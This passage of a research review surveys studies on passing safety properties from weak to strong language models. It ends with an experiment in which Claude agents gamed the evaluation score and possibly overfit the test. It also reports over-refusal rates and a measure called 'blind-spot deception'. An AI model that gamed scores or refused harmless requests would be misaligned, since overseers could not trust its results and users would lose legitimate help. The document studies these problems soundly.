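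The proofs cover linear students and squared error, and the experiments all use synthetic data, whereas the pilot trained GPT-2 models on text. There is also some evidence that a supervisor's accuracy is a decent guide in practice. On its image tasks, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found a high correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of the student trained on its labels. Those students were linear classifiers on a frozen pretrained model, which is fairly close to the setting of Li and Cai's theory.

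## What have later studies found about passing safety properties from weak to strong models?

Later studies have found that a strong model can learn fairness, robustness and judgements about harm from a weaker one. Whether it outperforms its supervisor depends on the property and the training, and it never did so for privacy. Most of these studies use better controls and larger models than the pilot, but no 2026 study appears to have measured toxicity or refusals directly in a weak-to-strong setup.

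### Fairness, robustness and privacy

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four properties with two Pythia models, a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million. The student was about 29 times the supervisor's size, a far wider gap than in the pilot.

| Property | Task | Measure | Training for the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year | Gap between the sexes in how often the model predicts a high income | A penalty when predictions vary with sex |
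| Robustness to unfamiliar text | Judge the sentiment of restyled sentences, some with Shakespearean wording | Accuracy | Random noise added to the model's representation of each word |
| Robustness to attacks | Six language tasks, with wording altered to fool a model | Accuracy on the altered text | Altered examples mixed into the training data |
| Privacy | Continue emails written by Enron employees | Share of the continuation that matches the real email | A cap on the influence of each example, plus random noise |

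The fairness penalty shows how such training works. For each person *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be 1 or 0 depending on sex, and let *ā* be its average. The model minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,(a_i - \bar{a})\,f(x_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second measures how much the predictions *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) vary with sex, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

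Pawelczyk and colleagues ran each test under three training regimes:

1. Neither model gets any training for the property.
2. The supervisor gets it, and the student then learns from the supervisor's labels in the ordinary way.
3. Both models get it.

Training neither model shows what advantage the student would have anyway, a kind of control that the pilot's toxicity test lacked. The results are also averages over several runs, whereas the pilot reported no repeated runs.

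The table shows where weak-to-strong generalization appeared. A result counted only if the student outperformed its supervisor and the strong ceiling outperformed the student.

| Who was trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

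Even where the result is "no", the student can still have gained something from its supervisor. When only the supervisor had fairness training, the student became fairer than in the control, but not fairer than its supervisor. In the tests with attacks, training raised the supervisor's accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%, and the student also improved but did not overtake it. For a safety property, matching the supervisor might be good enough.

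Conversely, robustness can seem to pass from supervisor to student even when the supervisor's labels contributed little. When only the supervisor had robustness training, the student scored 75% on unfamiliar text and the supervisor 72%. But the student also scored higher when neither model had that training, so larger models may simply cope better with odd wording.

When both models had the training, the student was trained for the property directly, so the weak labels alone don't explain its success. The fairness penalty, for example, needs each person's recorded sex, which the weak labels don't provide. The result does show that developers can add a safety objective to weak-to-strong training with little loss of accuracy, provided they can write the objective down. Accuracy on the main task fell by no more than 1.5% for fairness and robustness to attacks, while the gap between the sexes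 shrank by as much as 60%.

The pattern mostly held at other model sizes. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor and a one-billion-parameter student, results were similar for fairness and robustness to unfamiliar text. But students of the 70-million-parameter supervisor no longer beat it on robustness to attacks, even when both models were trained for that robustness. With the original supervisor and a 6.9-billion-parameter student, all three properties passed to the student when both models were trained for them.

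#### Why privacy did not pass on

| Who was trained for privacy | Supervisor's text matching real emails | Student's text matching real emails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

Larger models memorise more of their training data, other things being equal. Even the strong ceiling was no more private than the weak supervisor, so there was no better performance to elicit by training on the labels.

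Pawelczyk and colleagues used differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the resulting model. The guarantee covers only the emails in the supervisor's training set. The student trained on a separate set, and the test measured how much of that set it could reproduce. Although the supervisor's labels can show the student what a fair prediction looks like, they cannot limit how much the student memorises.

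This differs from the pilot's legal test, which was about reading privacy policies. A model could get full marks on that test and still reproduce someone's phone number from its training data.

### Judging which reply is less harmful

In the pilot's safety test, a model could have told safe prompts from unsafe ones by style alone. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models two replies to the same prompt and asking which was less harmful. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 4,000 examples each for initial training, weak labelling and testing.

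A given student generally became more accurate as its supervisor got larger, but the task left little room for improvement. After training on correct labels, even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, was right 92.45% of the time, and the smallest GPT-2 model was right 90.95% of the time. Such high scores from small models suggest that the harmful replies may have had obvious surface features.

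The more useful results concern calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Yao, Yang and colleagues prove that a student's calibration error cannot differ too much from its supervisor's if their predictions are similar. For a choice between two answers, their result becomes

$$|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{supervisor}}| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

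where *E* is the calibration error and *d* is the average divergence between the two models' predictions. A student that copies a badly calibrated supervisor closely will therefore be badly calibrated too.

The limit is loose in practice. Even if *d* is only 0.01, the errors can differ by 0.10, about twice the error of either of the smallest models (0.049 for Pythia and 0.042 for GPT-2). In the experiments, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for calibration.

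Longer training made students less accurate but better calibrated, as they became more like their small supervisors. The largest GPT-2 student's accuracy eventually fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. The pilot used one training schedule, so its results could also depend on when training stopped.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked at the student's mistakes, which the pilot did not analyse. They trained Llama models on two datasets of human preferences about harmlessness and counted how often the student's mistakes were confident ones made while its supervisor was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't require intent to deceive.

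On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, these cases made up 0.2% of the student's errors when both models learned by imitating preferred replies, and 45.7% when both learned by reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, HH-RLHF, the highest share was 16.2%, when the supervisor learned by imitation and the student by reinforcement learning.

This kind of error is worrying because the supervisor is least able to catch it. But there were only eight combinations of dataset and training method, and the way the errors are measured explains part of the pattern. A student counts as confidently wrong only if its score is far from the midpoint, and reinforcement learning spread the scores out more.

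### Testing what the student writes

A model that can recognise a harmful reply may still write one. Around the time of the pilot study, Tao and Li (2024) tested the replies that student models wrote, in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on some of the human preferences in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then trained larger student models on either its labels or the original human labels.

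GPT-4 compared the resulting replies on 100 prompts. For each of five students, the version trained on weak labels won about half the time. A test on 100 prompts could easily miss a difference of several percentage points, but a separate reward model also rated the weak labels as roughly equal to the human ones, or better.

One reason is that the human labels were unreliable. When the small model disagreed with them, it chose the higher-quality reply nearly half the time. Matching human feedback is therefore a less demanding standard than matching correct answers. The comparison also combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so it can't show whether the students became safer.

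Two papers from June 2026 measure refusals, but neither uses a weak model to train a stronger one. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), an aligned model steers another model's output during generation. Across five pairs of models, this raised refusals on AdvBench, one of the pilot's sources of unsafe prompts, from 38.1% to 91.5%. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 5.6% to 40.0%. A repeat of the pilot would need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones.

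*SafeSteer* (2026) trains a student on the outputs of a teacher steered towards safety. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not learn to do the same. This shows that a student can learn caution without copying its teacher's excessive refusals. A useful follow-up would test whether this holds when the teacher is also the less capable model.

### Learning from a weak agent's failures

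In July 2025, Ye, Xiao, Hui and three other researchers returned to the subject in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025). The pilot studied single answers, while this paper studied agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions. Its main experiments used Llama-2-7B as the supervisor and Llama-2-13B as the student, both far larger than the pilot's models.

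The supervisor first learns from expert demonstrations, then attempts each task several times. The method merges attempts that begin with the same actions into a tree, which branches where they diverge. For example, if two shopping attempts start with the same search, but one picks a suitable product and the other picks one that is too expensive, the branch shows that the choice of product mattered.

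The student can learn from this tree in two ways. One is to train it to prefer the more successful of two branches. The other is to search the tree for the best path and train the student to imitate it. The search chooses each branch *v* by the highest value of

$$\frac{r(v)}{c(v)} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c(v)}}$$

Here *r*(*v*) is the branch's total reward, *c*(*v*) is the number of visits to it, and *C* is the total number of visits. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried.

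The table gives average rewards out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and AlfWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

| Model | WebShop | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 47.1 | 44.8 |
| Student trained on pairs of branches | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| Student trained on the best paths | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Strong model trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Strong model with further training on expert preferences (the paper's ceiling) | 58.3 | 59.0 |

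The best-path student has a PGR of 0.88 on WebShop and 0.89 on AlfWorld, measured against the paper's ceiling. It also beat the strong model trained only on expert demonstrations. Over five runs, that advantage was very unlikely to be due to chance, so it has much better statistical support than the pilot's results had.

The tree itself seems to help. In a separate AlfWorld experiment with Llama-3-8B, training on random pairs of attempts gave a reward of 60.4, compared with 61.9 for pairs from the tree and 65.7 for the best paths.

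However, the supervision is stronger than it sounds, because the environment reliably scores the weak agent's attempts. The original problem is hard because nobody can reliably tell which attempts succeeded.

These scores also measure task success, not safety. An agent gets full marks for buying the right product or putting an object in the right place. Ye, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment on to the student, but they did not test this.

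### Automating the search for better methods

The 2023 experiment recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on human preferences between chat replies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to this kind of task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with newer models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap.

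They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that gain may have come from fitting the test. They also gamed the score in several ways the researchers had not predicted. Testing the methods on other tasks is a fairer check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on code.

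Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, shows both why this approach can work and how it can fail. It treats the weak label as evidence, not as the answer, and combines it with the strong model's own opinion:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{weak label}) \propto P(\text{weak label} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time and prefers reply B, while the strong model is 90% confident that reply A is better. The formula gives A a 75% chance of being better, so the method overrides the weak label. If the strong model has no preference, A's chance is 25%, and the method keeps the weak label. The method trains the student on these revised labels, then uses the student's predictions to revise them again.

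Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. They had not yet tried letting the model reason before choosing.
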